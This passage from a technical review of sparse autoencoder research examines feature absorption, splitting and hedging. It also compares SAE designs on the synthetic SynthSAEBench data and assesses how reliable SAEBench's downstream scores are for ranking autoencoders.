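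Their best-documented real case is the word "short". An SAE with 16,000 latents on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B has a latent that detects words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. This latent does not fire on "short"; a latent specific to that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has only about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the S direction, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the S direction. Zeroing it affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. After the researchers removed the S direction from the "short" latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using information about the letter S that someone relying on the "starts with S" latent would have missed.

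An L0 penalty can also make it worthwhile to accept some error. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a related case, in which one shared direction such as "fruit" replaces $k$ active children such as "apple" and "pear". If each child differs from the shared direction by a residual of size $\alpha$, separate latents cost $k\lambda$, while the shared latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$. The shared latent is cheaper when

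$$\lambda > \alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ for two active children and $1.25\alpha^2$ for five, so larger families merge more easily. The switch came within 15 per cent of this threshold in all 30 simulated settings.

### Feature splitting and wider dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that feature splitting explains why most designs in SAEBench got worse at SCR as they got wider. In feature splitting, a general latent in a narrow SAE becomes several more specific ones in a wider SAE.

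Splitting isn't always a problem. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A user can easily find both, and a two-latent probe recovers the whole concept. Absorption is worse because the gaps it leaves look arbitrary. A user who inspects a "starts with S" latent wouldn't guess that it fails to fire on "short".

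Even tidy splitting hurts results on tests that allow only a few latents, though. Suppose a parent feature $p$ always occurs with one of four more specific features, each active on 10 per cent of tokens. A faithful dictionary with five latents, one per feature, has an L0 of 0.8. A split dictionary with four latents, each representing $p$ plus one specific feature, has an L0 of 0.4 and also reconstructs the input without error. But it has no separate latent for $p$. Its best single latent detects only a quarter of the cases where $p$ is present, for a balanced accuracy of 62.5 per cent, and a probe needs all four latents to reach 100 per cent.

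A wider SAE has room for more of these specific latents, so 20 zeroed latents would cover less of a general concept. The hypothesis also fits the improvement of Matryoshka SAEs with width, because their nested loss protects general latents. But Karvonen and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis, supported by earlier work on splitting and by the pattern of scores, not by a count of the latents that carry gender or profession at each width. It also overlaps with the rival explanation that zeroing 20 latents changes too little of a wide SAE, since splitting is one reason a wider SAE would need more latents zeroed.

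Bussmann and colleagues give more direct evidence that general latents break up into more specific ones as SAEs get wider. They trained SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents on a small model trained on children's stories. In the 300-latent SAE, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In the 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on either name, and each name had its own latent. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it isn't evidence of how common the problem is. They also cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that when the dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the larger SAE's latents represent new concepts. The rest represent much the same concepts as before, but more sparsely.

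Optimising for sparsity can merge even independent features. With ten colours and ten shapes, a faithful dictionary needs 20 latents, two of which are active for each coloured shape. A dictionary with 100 latents can instead give each combination, such as "red triangle", its own latent, which halves L0. Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition. At its limit, it produces the lookup table with an L0 of 1 and no error. SAEs of ordinary width can move part of the way towards that useless extreme.

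### What a nested loss changes

A Matryoshka SAE also has to reconstruct the activation vector from its first few latents alone. In the two-feature example, suppose the smallest nested dictionary contains only the parent latent. If this latent doesn't fire on $p + c$, the nested reconstruction is zero and the squared error is 2. If it outputs $p$, only $c$ is missing and the error is 1. Averaged over all tokens, the error is 0.2 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

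Absorption therefore adds 0.1 to the loss before sparsity is counted. If each active latent in the full dictionary adds a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$, absorption reduces that penalty by $0.1\lambda$, so it lowers the total loss only when $\lambda$ is above 1. But then no feature of size 1 would be worth its own latent, because activating the latent would add a penalty of more than 1 to remove an error of only 1. In this example, then, the nested loss prevents absorption whenever the features are worth representing separately.

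This protection makes the better dictionary look worse on the frontier, because the parent latent fires on all its cases again and L0 rises from 0.4 back to 0.5.

### Feature hedging

The nested loss creates a second problem, because writing $p$ exactly isn't the best that a single latent can do. Suppose its direction tilts by an angle $\theta$ from $p$ towards $c$, and there are no offsets. With the best activation on each token, the average squared error is

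$$E(\theta) = 0.5 - 0.3\cos^2\theta - 0.1\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

The error is smallest when $\tan 2\theta = 2/3$, which makes $\theta$ about 17 degrees. The tilt reduces the error from 0.10 to 0.07 and leaves L0 unchanged. On tokens with $p$ alone, however, the latent now also adds about 0.28 of $c$ to the reconstruction. The latent still detects $p$ perfectly in this example, but zeroing it would also change $c$.

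Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (*Feature Hedging*, 2025) call this feature hedging. They calculated the loss of a one-latent SAE for the same frequencies (30 per cent parent alone, 10 per cent both) and found that it is lowest when the latent lies between $p$ and $p + c$, both with and without an L1 penalty. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help because the child never appears without the parent, so mixing in $c$ doesn't make the latent fire more often.

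Hedging occurs when an SAE has too few latents for all the features and a missing feature correlates with one that has a latent, even if the two features don't form a hierarchy. If the correlation is negative, the latent picks up a negative amount of the missing feature. If the correlation is positive but the missing feature can also occur alone, mixing the two makes the latent fire more often, and a high enough L1 penalty can then prevent hedging.

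| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for low error |
| Typical condition | One feature implies another | Features correlate and one has no latent |
| Gets worse with | More latents | Fewer latents |
| Parent latent in the example | Silent on a quarter of its cases | Tilted towards the child |
| Gain on the frontier | Lower L0 | Lower error |

Both faults improve the frontier, and because they respond to width in opposite ways, changing the width only trades one for the other.

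To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the existing latents' directions moved along those of the new latents by more than chance. Absorption shouldn't cause this movement, since it affects when a parent latent fires but not the latent's direction. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest width they tried.

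One case looks much like the toy example. A single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most along the new direction was the one for the HTML attribute that marks such links. It had apparently been representing part of the more specific concept.

BatchTopK SAEs showed more hedging than SAEs with an L1 penalty. The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages some mixed latents. If so, part of BatchTopK's better reconstruction might come from hedging, though they didn't test this.

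### Balancing the two faults

Matryoshka SAEs are especially prone to hedging because their smallest nested dictionaries are effectively very narrow SAEs. Chanin and colleagues therefore propose a balance Matryoshka SAE, which gives each nested loss its own weight.

The two-feature example shows what the weight does. Let the loss on the parent latent alone have weight $\beta$, and the loss on both latents have weight 1. Apart from any sparsity penalty, the best tilt then satisfies

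$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1 + \beta}$$

With equal weights ($\beta = 1$), the tilt is about 9 degrees, and the full dictionary has an error of about 0.008 at an L0 of 0.5. The absorbed dictionary has no error at an L0 of 0.4, so this Matryoshka SAE is worse on both error and L0. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 reduces the tilt to about 4 degrees, but it also reduces the penalty for absorption from 0.1 to 0.025, so absorption lowers the total loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25.

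Chanin and colleagues tested the idea on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with five nested dictionaries of 128 to 32,768 latents. They weighted each dictionary's loss at a fixed fraction of the next larger dictionary's, and trained ten SAEs for each fraction. SAEs trained with a fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest dictionary's loss a weight of 0.32, did better than both standard Matryoshka SAEs and ordinary SAEs on k-sparse probing, splitting and TPP, and their absorption stayed low.

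SCR, however, seemed to improve with more weight on the small dictionaries. SCR and TPP should measure the same thing, and the researchers write that they "do not fully understand the discrepancy", so it is hard to say whether the remedy gives better latents overall or only improves scores on some tests.

A single weight also can't work well for every child. In a toy model where three children appeared with the parent 2, 20 and 50 per cent of the time, the best single weight still left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging towards the most common. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent but haven't tried it.

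### Equal error and equal L0

Absorption and hedging both move an SAE to a better point on the frontier. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, shows that even two codes at exactly the same point can preserve different information. His result concerns readouts, which are linear predictors fitted to the activation vectors or to their reconstructions. He fits them by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty $\rho$ on large weights. For $n$ activation vectors stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, the predictions for a list of target values $y$ are

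$$K_X\,y, \qquad K_X = X\,(X^\top X + n\rho I)^{-1}X^\top$$

The distortion of a readout is the squared difference between the predictions from the original vectors and those from the reconstructions, $\|K_X y - K_{\hat{X}}\,y\|^2$.

Proposition 1 states that, for any positive $\rho$, there are two codes with the same decoder, L0, total error and average distortion, each of which preserves some readout better than the other does. The construction has two tokens and two dimensions:

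$$X = \begin{pmatrix} a & 0 \\ 0 & a \end{pmatrix}, \quad \hat{X}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} a + s & 0 \\ 0 & a \end{pmatrix}, \quad \hat{X}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} a & 0 \\ 0 & a + s \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is one token and uses one latent, so both codes have an L0 of 1. Each code stretches one token by $s$, so both have a squared error of $s^2$.

Let $a = 1$, $s = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, and consider a readout that should give 1 on the first token and 0 on the second. For the first token, it predicts $a^2/(a^2 + 2\rho) = 0.5$ from the original vectors, 0.69 from $\hat{X}_1$ (a distortion of 0.037), and 0.5 from $\hat{X}_2$ (no distortion). The results are reversed for a readout that picks out the second token.

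This damage is fairly mild. The stretched token is still easy to recognise, and the difference between the codes vanishes as $\rho$ approaches zero, because a probe without a penalty can undo the stretch. The proposition shows only that MSE and L0 don't determine which readouts the error will affect. It doesn't show that one code has better features, since both use the same latents.

Better reconstruction limits this problem. Deshpande proves that, for a fixed $\rho$ and activation vectors of bounded size, a small enough reconstruction error keeps every distortion small. But better reconstruction can't fix absorption. The absorbed dictionary has no reconstruction error, so every readout from its reconstruction is preserved, but its parent latent still misses a quarter of its cases.

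These examples prove that L0 and reconstruction error cannot determine an SAE's features. But they don't show how often the frontier and downstream usefulness rank SAEs differently in practice. That depends on how many of a model's features form hierarchies or correlate, which nobody knows, and on which of the possible solutions training finds.

Deshpande also tested how much ordinary training allows readouts to differ. He added a loss term that penalises readout distortion and trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, with the term used for only one SAE in each pair. Reconstruction error differed by at most 0.31 per cent within a pair, and L0 was about 31 throughout, but the term still cut average distortion by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent. About two thirds of randomly chosen readouts clearly improved, while 9 to 10 per cent clearly got worse. In a separate synthetic test, he specified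 a family of readouts to protect, and their distortion fell by 25 per cent without visibly worsening reconstruction.

Preserving the readouts better did not generally improve downstream results. Compared with ordinary SAEs, the new SAEs' reconstructions kept GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text slightly closer to the original model's, but accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points on a test where the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. On one closely matched pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, probes restricted to five latents did marginally worse with the new term. This is only one pair, but it illustrates how an SAE can preserve more information in its reconstruction without concentrating it in a few latents.

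## Does the mismatch appear when the true features are known?

The mismatch appears when researchers generate the activation vectors themselves and so know every true feature. In the largest such test, the SAE design with the best reconstruction does poorly at finding the features, and Matryoshka SAEs find them best despite poor reconstruction. But a second team ran SAEs on the same data and got a different ranking, in which reconstruction predicted feature recovery well.

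Earlier attempts used real networks with partly known features. As Chanin recounts, a team led by Adam Karvonen tested SAEs in 2024 on networks trained on Othello and chess, where researchers can read concepts such as "there is a knight on F3" from the board. That year, Makelov, Lange and Nanda used labels to build dictionaries for a well-studied sentence-completion task, to compare SAEs against. Both approaches give researchers some concepts to look for, but not a complete list of what the network represents.

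### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso turn the superposition hypothesis into a program. It makes each activation vector by adding up a few feature directions, and the SAE sees only the sum. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and works as follows:

1. Draw a random number for each feature from a normal distribution. Slight correlations between these numbers make some features fire together more often than chance.
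2. Switch on every feature whose number exceeds its threshold. A feature that should fire on 10 per cent of samples has a threshold of 1.28, because a standard normal number exceeds 1.28 a tenth of the time. Firing rates fall from 40 per cent for the most common feature to 0.05 per cent for the rarest.
3. Give each active feature a strength $c_i$, which averages between 4 and 5.
4. Switch off every child feature whose parent is off, and keep at most one child per parent. "Dog" can then fire only with "animal", and never with its sibling "bird". A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
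5. Add the active features' directions $f_i$ and a constant offset:

$$x = \sum_i c_i f_i + b$$

Of the features, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The other 5,504 belong to no tree. On average, 34 features are active at once, so the true L0 is 34.

The feature directions are random vectors of length 1, which the program pushes slightly apart. The cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour still averages about 0.15, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

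They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they believe that SAEs on language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. No SAE of this width can represent every feature, so the test encourages hedging in every design.

### Two measures of recovery

The first measure is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which despite its name is an average of cosine similarities. It pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. If $d_j$ is a latent's direction, scaled to length 1, then for 4,096 latents

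$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |d_j \cdot f_i|$$

A perfect dictionary scores 1. A random one would score roughly 0.15, since even a random direction has some feature that close to it.

The second measure treats each latent as a detector for the true feature nearest to it in direction. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them:

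$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

SynthSAEBench reports the average over all latents.

Absorption lowers both measures. In the earlier two-feature example, the absorbed dictionary's parent latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, so its F1 is 0.86. The absorbing latent has a cosine of 0.71 with $c$, so the pair's MCC is 0.85, even though the reconstruction is perfect.

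A high MCC doesn't guarantee that latents fire when they should. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a TopK SAE on a toy network and found a latent closely aligned with each of the network's 22 features. But for two of the features, the matched latent never fired in 500 samples that contained the feature, despite absolute cosines above 0.999. In both cases, two features pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, so using the absolute value of the cosine matched the same latent to both. The latent could fire for only one of them because activations can't be negative. MCC also uses absolute values, although its one-to-one pairing prevents the same latent from counting twice.

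### Five designs on the same data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained basic, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs on 200 million samples each, at L0 values from 15 to 45 with five random seeds per value. To make the L0 values match, they adjusted the sparsity penalty of the basic and JumpReLU SAEs automatically during training.

Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and F1 but explained relatively little of the variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but scored poorly on MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs fell in between, with similar results on all three measures. For most SAEs, the spread between seeds was too small to see on the charts, so chance in training can't explain the ranking. This small spread is a big advantage over SAEBench, where training enough seeds to average out the noise is often too expensive.

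Most of these results appear only as curves. Matryoshka had the best average F1, at about 0.88. To audit the downstream tests, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of the same five designs on this data and reports MCCs from 0.56 to 0.79. Even the best dictionaries therefore fall well short of the true one. Linear classifiers trained with the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the data contains the information needed to detect them.

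F1 and MCC can also disagree about which L0 is best. A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision, so for most designs F1 peaks and then falls, while MCC stays high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an L0 of 25 for most of their further experiments because it suited most designs. This is below the true L0 of 34, presumably because the SAEs have no latents for three quarters of the features.

The comparison between BatchTopK and Matryoshka is less controlled here than in SAEBench because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave Matryoshka SAEs a new auxiliary loss. They added it because many Matryoshka latents stopped firing at low L0. The loss trains the dead latents of each nested dictionary on that dictionary's error. It improved MCC and F1, especially at low L0, but at an L0 of 15, Matryoshka still had many nearly dead latents and its scores dropped.

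### How Matching Pursuit reconstructs without the features

Matching Pursuit SAEs, the rival design from *From Flat to Hierarchical*, have no separate encoder. They choose latents one after another, each time looking at the part of the activation vector that the earlier choices haven't explained. Starting from $r_0 = x$, step $t$ picks the latent whose direction has the largest product with the remainder and subtracts its contribution:

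$$j_t = \arg\max_j\; d_j \cdot r_t$$

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_{j_t} \cdot r_t)\, d_{j_t}$$

After $k$ steps, the reconstruction is the sum of everything subtracted.

An ordinary encoder chooses all its latents at once, while Matching Pursuit chooses each one to reduce the error left by those before it. When features overlap, this lets it reduce the error with latents unrelated to the input. Suppose the remaining error consists of rare features that have no latent. Among 4,096 directions, one will still partly align with this error by chance. On a rough calculation with random directions, the best one removes about 2 per cent of the squared error in 768 dimensions and about 5 per cent in 256. Ten such choices would remove about 16 per cent and 40 per cent respectively. Each choice improves the reconstruction but makes a latent fire when its own feature is absent.

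Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the role of overlap by changing the number of dimensions from 768 to values between 256 and 1,536, with the number of features fixed. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap. More overlap reduced the explained variance for the other designs but increased it for Matching Pursuit, even as Matching Pursuit's MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that Matching Pursuit overfits to overlap. The pattern fits this explanation well, although they infer the mechanism from the scores and don't trace which latents fire wrongly.

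In SAEBench, most of the disagreements with the frontier came from Matryoshka SAEs. Matching Pursuit SAEs show the opposite mismatch, with the best frontier but poor latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the Matching Pursuit SAEs Chanin trained on language models in 2025 also reconstructed well but scored poorly on SAEBench.

### TopK and the basic design on a toy network

Bal compared TopK with the basic design on a much smaller problem. His toy network learned to compress 32 input features into eight dimensions and restore them. Each feature was zero 95 per cent of the time, so only 1.6 were active on average. The network ignored the ten least important features and represented the other 22. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's eight-dimensional activations, using three seeds per setting. He counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at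 least 0.90 with it.

| Design | L0 | Squared error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| Basic | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| Basic | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| TopK | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| Basic | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

In the first two rows, TopK has ten times lower error than the basic design at a slightly lower L0, but recovers no more features. With about ten active latents, its error is five to six times lower and recovery is equal. A researcher who looked only at the frontier would wrongly expect TopK to learn a much better dictionary.

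However, this mismatch occurs at L0 values that are unreasonably high for the problem. Eight well-chosen directions are enough to write any vector in eight dimensions exactly, so an SAE with 13 active latents can reconstruct the vectors without finding the true features. As L0 falls towards the true value, the two rankings begin to agree, and in the last two rows TopK has both the lower error and the better recovery. Bal's results therefore support using the frontier as a guide when the code is sparse, and are evidence against it only when L0 is far too high.

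### Does the hierarchy favour Matryoshka?

The main objection to SynthSAEBench is that its trees may favour Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested loss protects parent latents from absorption. The settings strengthen this objection, because the smallest nested dictionary in the Matryoshka SAEs has 128 latents, one for each of the 128 roots. These roots are also the 128 most frequent features, since the program numbers features level by level, from the most frequent to the rarest. Someone training an SAE on a language model couldn't choose the dictionary size so well, because they wouldn't know how many general features the model has.

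Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the data in several ways, but none of their ablations removed the trees. They made the trees deeper, with two children per parent and six levels below each root, and Matryoshka still had the best MCC and F1. They also set the random correlations to zero, and the broad pattern held. That is a weak test because the standard correlations are already small, typically around 0.05 between the random numbers behind two features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the trees create much stronger dependence.

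Strengthening the correlations between features increased the variance that most designs explained but slightly lowered their F1. This is what one would expect if the SAEs mix correlated features, as in hedging. It also shows that reconstruction can improve while latent quality falls, even when the design stays the same.

Matryoshka lost its lead when the strength of each feature varied widely from sample to sample. The basic SAEs then had the best MCC of all five designs, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why. Nobody knows how widely feature strengths vary in a language model, so it is harder to apply the exact ranking there.

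In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with independent features and no hierarchy. They generated 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. The SAEs therefore had enough latents for every feature, and their target L0 matched the average number of active features.

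In the first version, all features were equally frequent. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In the second version, some features were far more frequent than others, as in real models. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

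Matryoshka has no lead on flat data, which supports the objection. But the second version still shows a different kind of mismatch, because four designs that look equal on reconstruction differ about fivefold in how many features they find. Absorption can't explain this difference, since the data contain no parent and child features.

Besides lacking trees, this data has features that overlap more than those in SynthSAEBench. With 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, the cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is roughly 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. This makes the features much harder to tell apart, which might hide an advantage that Matryoshka would have on easier data. A cleaner test would remove the trees from SynthSAEBench and keep everything else the same.

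### A conflicting ranking

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench with its trees in place. They measured recovery as the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent.

| Design | Target L0 | Explained variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.799 | 0.322 |
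| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.773 | 0.309 |
| TopK | 100 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The absolute numbers in these results support Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that high explained variance can go with poor recovery. But explained variance still works very well here for choosing between designs. It gives the same order as recovery at an L0 of 20, and at 100 it only swaps JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which are nearly tied on both measures. Matryoshka, the best of five designs in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment, comes last here.

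Differences in SAE width probably explain part of the conflict. Korznikov and colleagues don't give the width of these SAEs, but it was almost certainly more than 4,096. With only 4,096 latents, each would have to cover four features on average, and a latent equally aligned with four orthogonal features has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with each, too low for a recovery score of 0.825. A wider SAE should mix features less and has more room for rare ones, which matters because the recovery score weights rare and common features equally. MCC measures how good the available latents are, which is fairer when the SAE is too narrow to cover every feature.

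The two studies also trained their SAEs differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave Matryoshka its own auxiliary loss and tuned JumpReLU for the synthetic data, and they did not train a plain TopK SAE. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own toy experiment. They suspect that TopK succeeded in that experiment because the setup was simplified, since TopK did not stand out in the same way on real language-model activations.

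Without a run that varies width and training separately, we can't tell which difference reverses the ranking. Matryoshka has no lead on Bussmann and colleagues' chess model, which is some independent evidence that its advantage isn't general, since board concepts don't depend on anyone's choice of synthetic data. Whether Matryoshka finds truer features therefore depends on the data, and perhaps on the SAE being too narrow to represent them all. The case against Matching Pursuit's reconstruction depends more on overlap than on trees, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit only on data that had both.

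## Are the downstream scores reliable enough to rank autoencoders?

The best downstream scores can rank very different SAEs, but few can separate close variants of one design. SCR and TPP, two of the tests used to argue against the frontier, also have faults that more careful measurement would not fix. Most of the evidence comes from Chanin's 2026 audit of SAEBench, which covers SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and two versions of k-sparse probing, the original with five datasets and a newer one with 113. The newer version also uses held-out examples to choose how strongly to penalize large weights in each classifier.

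### Scoring one autoencoder five times

Chanin took a public JumpReLU SAE with 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope and ran every test on it five times with different random seeds. The SAE stayed the same, so any difference between the runs is noise in the test. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level:

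$$|\Delta|^* = t\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 2.78 \times 1.41 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The value of $t$ is high because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Original probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
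| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Original probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | about 0.03 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | about 0.06 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The rows for 20 latents come from applying the formula to the standard deviations he lists. They matter most here because Karvonen and colleagues used 20 latents for their main SCR and TPP results, whereas the audit treats 10 as the standard setting. For TPP with 20 latents, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself, so another SAE would have to score more than twice as high for a single run to show that it was better.

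Chanin repeated the experiment on three other public SAEs, for Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. He writes that the standard deviations differ by up to about a factor of two, but for TPP with 20 latents they range from 0.001 on GPT-2 small to 0.021 on the second Gemma SAE, so a general threshold for TPP is not much use.

RAVEL's precision is a little misleading. The cause and isolation scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but the standard deviation of their average, the final score, is only 0.001. It would be about 0.013 if the errors were independent, so the errors must nearly cancel, presumably because a run that changes more of the intended facts also disturbs more of the others.

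Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the thresholds. With $S$ runs each, the factor $\sqrt{2}$ becomes $\sqrt{2/S}$, and $t$ also shrinks once $S$ exceeds three. Chanin reports thresholds of roughly $1.6s$ for three runs and $1.0s$ for five, but his formula gives about $2.3s$ and $1.5s$.

However, the single-run thresholds may be too strict for comparisons within SAEBench. The benchmark can prepare texts and classifiers once and reuse them for every SAE, so some of the noise affects all SAEs alike and cancels in comparisons. Chanin turned this reuse off to make his runs independent, and he doesn't measure how much noise would cancel. Even a ranking that is stable on one set of texts could change on another.

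### Scores during training

The second experiment evaluates SAEs at 28 points during Chanin's four long training runs, which cover BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with L0 values of 50 and 100. With 500 latents, SCR and TPP both fell as training proceeded. Taken at face value, this would mean that an SAE gets worse the longer it trains.

The results are less clear with 20 latents. TPP changed little, by between −0.017 and +0.014 per billion tokens. SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.070 per billion tokens for the two BatchTopK SAEs but rose by 0.008 for the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50.

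Chanin assumes that training improves an SAE, so he treats a steady decline in scores as a fault in the test. This assumption is doubtful for SCR, because absorption grew with training in Karvonen and colleagues' December 2024 results, and absorption should lower SCR. Matryoshka SAEs largely avoid absorption, so scores on a valid SCR test could fall for BatchTopK but not for Matryoshka, which is roughly what happened with 20 latents. Measuring absorption in the same 28 snapshots would help to settle this, but the audit doesn't include it. Absorption explains the results less well with 50 or more latents, where SCR fell for the Matryoshka SAEs too.

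He also measured how well each score separates the four SAEs by dividing the spread between their average scores by the typical jitter of a single SAE's score from one snapshot to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for MSE. Among the downstream tests, the 113-dataset suite had the highest ratio, at 5.4 to 6.6, followed by original one-latent probing at 4.2 and SCR with up to 20 latents at 3.5 to 3.9. The ratio was 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretability. SCR with 20 latents thus separates these SAEs better than two of the tests he recommends.

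This comparison favors MSE because two of the SAEs have twice the L0 of the other two, and a higher L0 improves reconstruction almost automatically.

A second set of SAEs removes that advantage. It has four Matryoshka variants, all with an L0 of 100, which differ only in how many nested dictionary sizes the training draws at random at each step (one to four, besides the full dictionary). Chanin trained each variant from three random seeds for 300 million tokens. He then split the variation in each score into three parts: differences between variants, differences between seeds of the same variant, and changes between snapshots of the same run.

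| Score | Variant | Training seed | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Probing, 113 datasets, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Next-token loss | 16% | 12% | 72% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 20 latents | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| Original probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| TPP, 20 latents | 5% | 15% | 80% |

In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20 per cent in fewer than one in a thousand trials. In the real data, it exceeded 20 per cent for only seven of the 34 scores: MSE, three other basic measures including explained variance, RAVEL, and the 113-dataset suite with one latent and with five. Next-token loss, on which loss recovered depends, was not among them. Part of the share in the snapshot column comes from steady improvement during training, so the table understates how well MSE separates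 the variants.

For SCR and original one-latent probing, most of the variation in scores came from the training seed. Someone who trained each variant once and compared the scores would mainly be comparing seeds. In original one-latent probing, each of the three seeds produced a different best variant, although this would happen by chance 38 per cent of the time.

The tests also agree less on similar SAEs. Their average rank correlation (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse) drops from +0.44 in the first set to +0.08 among the four variants. Among those variants, original probing with one latent has a correlation of −0.4 with original probing with ten latents.

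MSE was best for the variant with one nested size on all three seeds, while the most reliable downstream test, the 113-dataset suite with five latents, gave its highest score to the variant with two sizes on all three. If the top variant on a given score were random, it would be the same on all three seeds only one time in 16. This is decent evidence that the best SAE for reconstruction differs from the best for probing even within one design, but it concerns only the top place among four very similar variants.

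### Scores against the true features

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing, so in the third experiment Chanin built synthetic versions of three tests and ran them on his 35 SynthSAEBench SAEs. The probing tasks test whether a particular feature, or some combination of features, is active. An SCR task uses a classifier biased by training on data in which two features always occur together. A TPP task uses four child features of the same parent. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so he could not check them this way.

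The table lists rank correlations with MCC, the measure of how closely an SAE's directions match the true ones:

| Test | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features (1, 4, 16 latents) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Probing, combined features (1, 4, 16) | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

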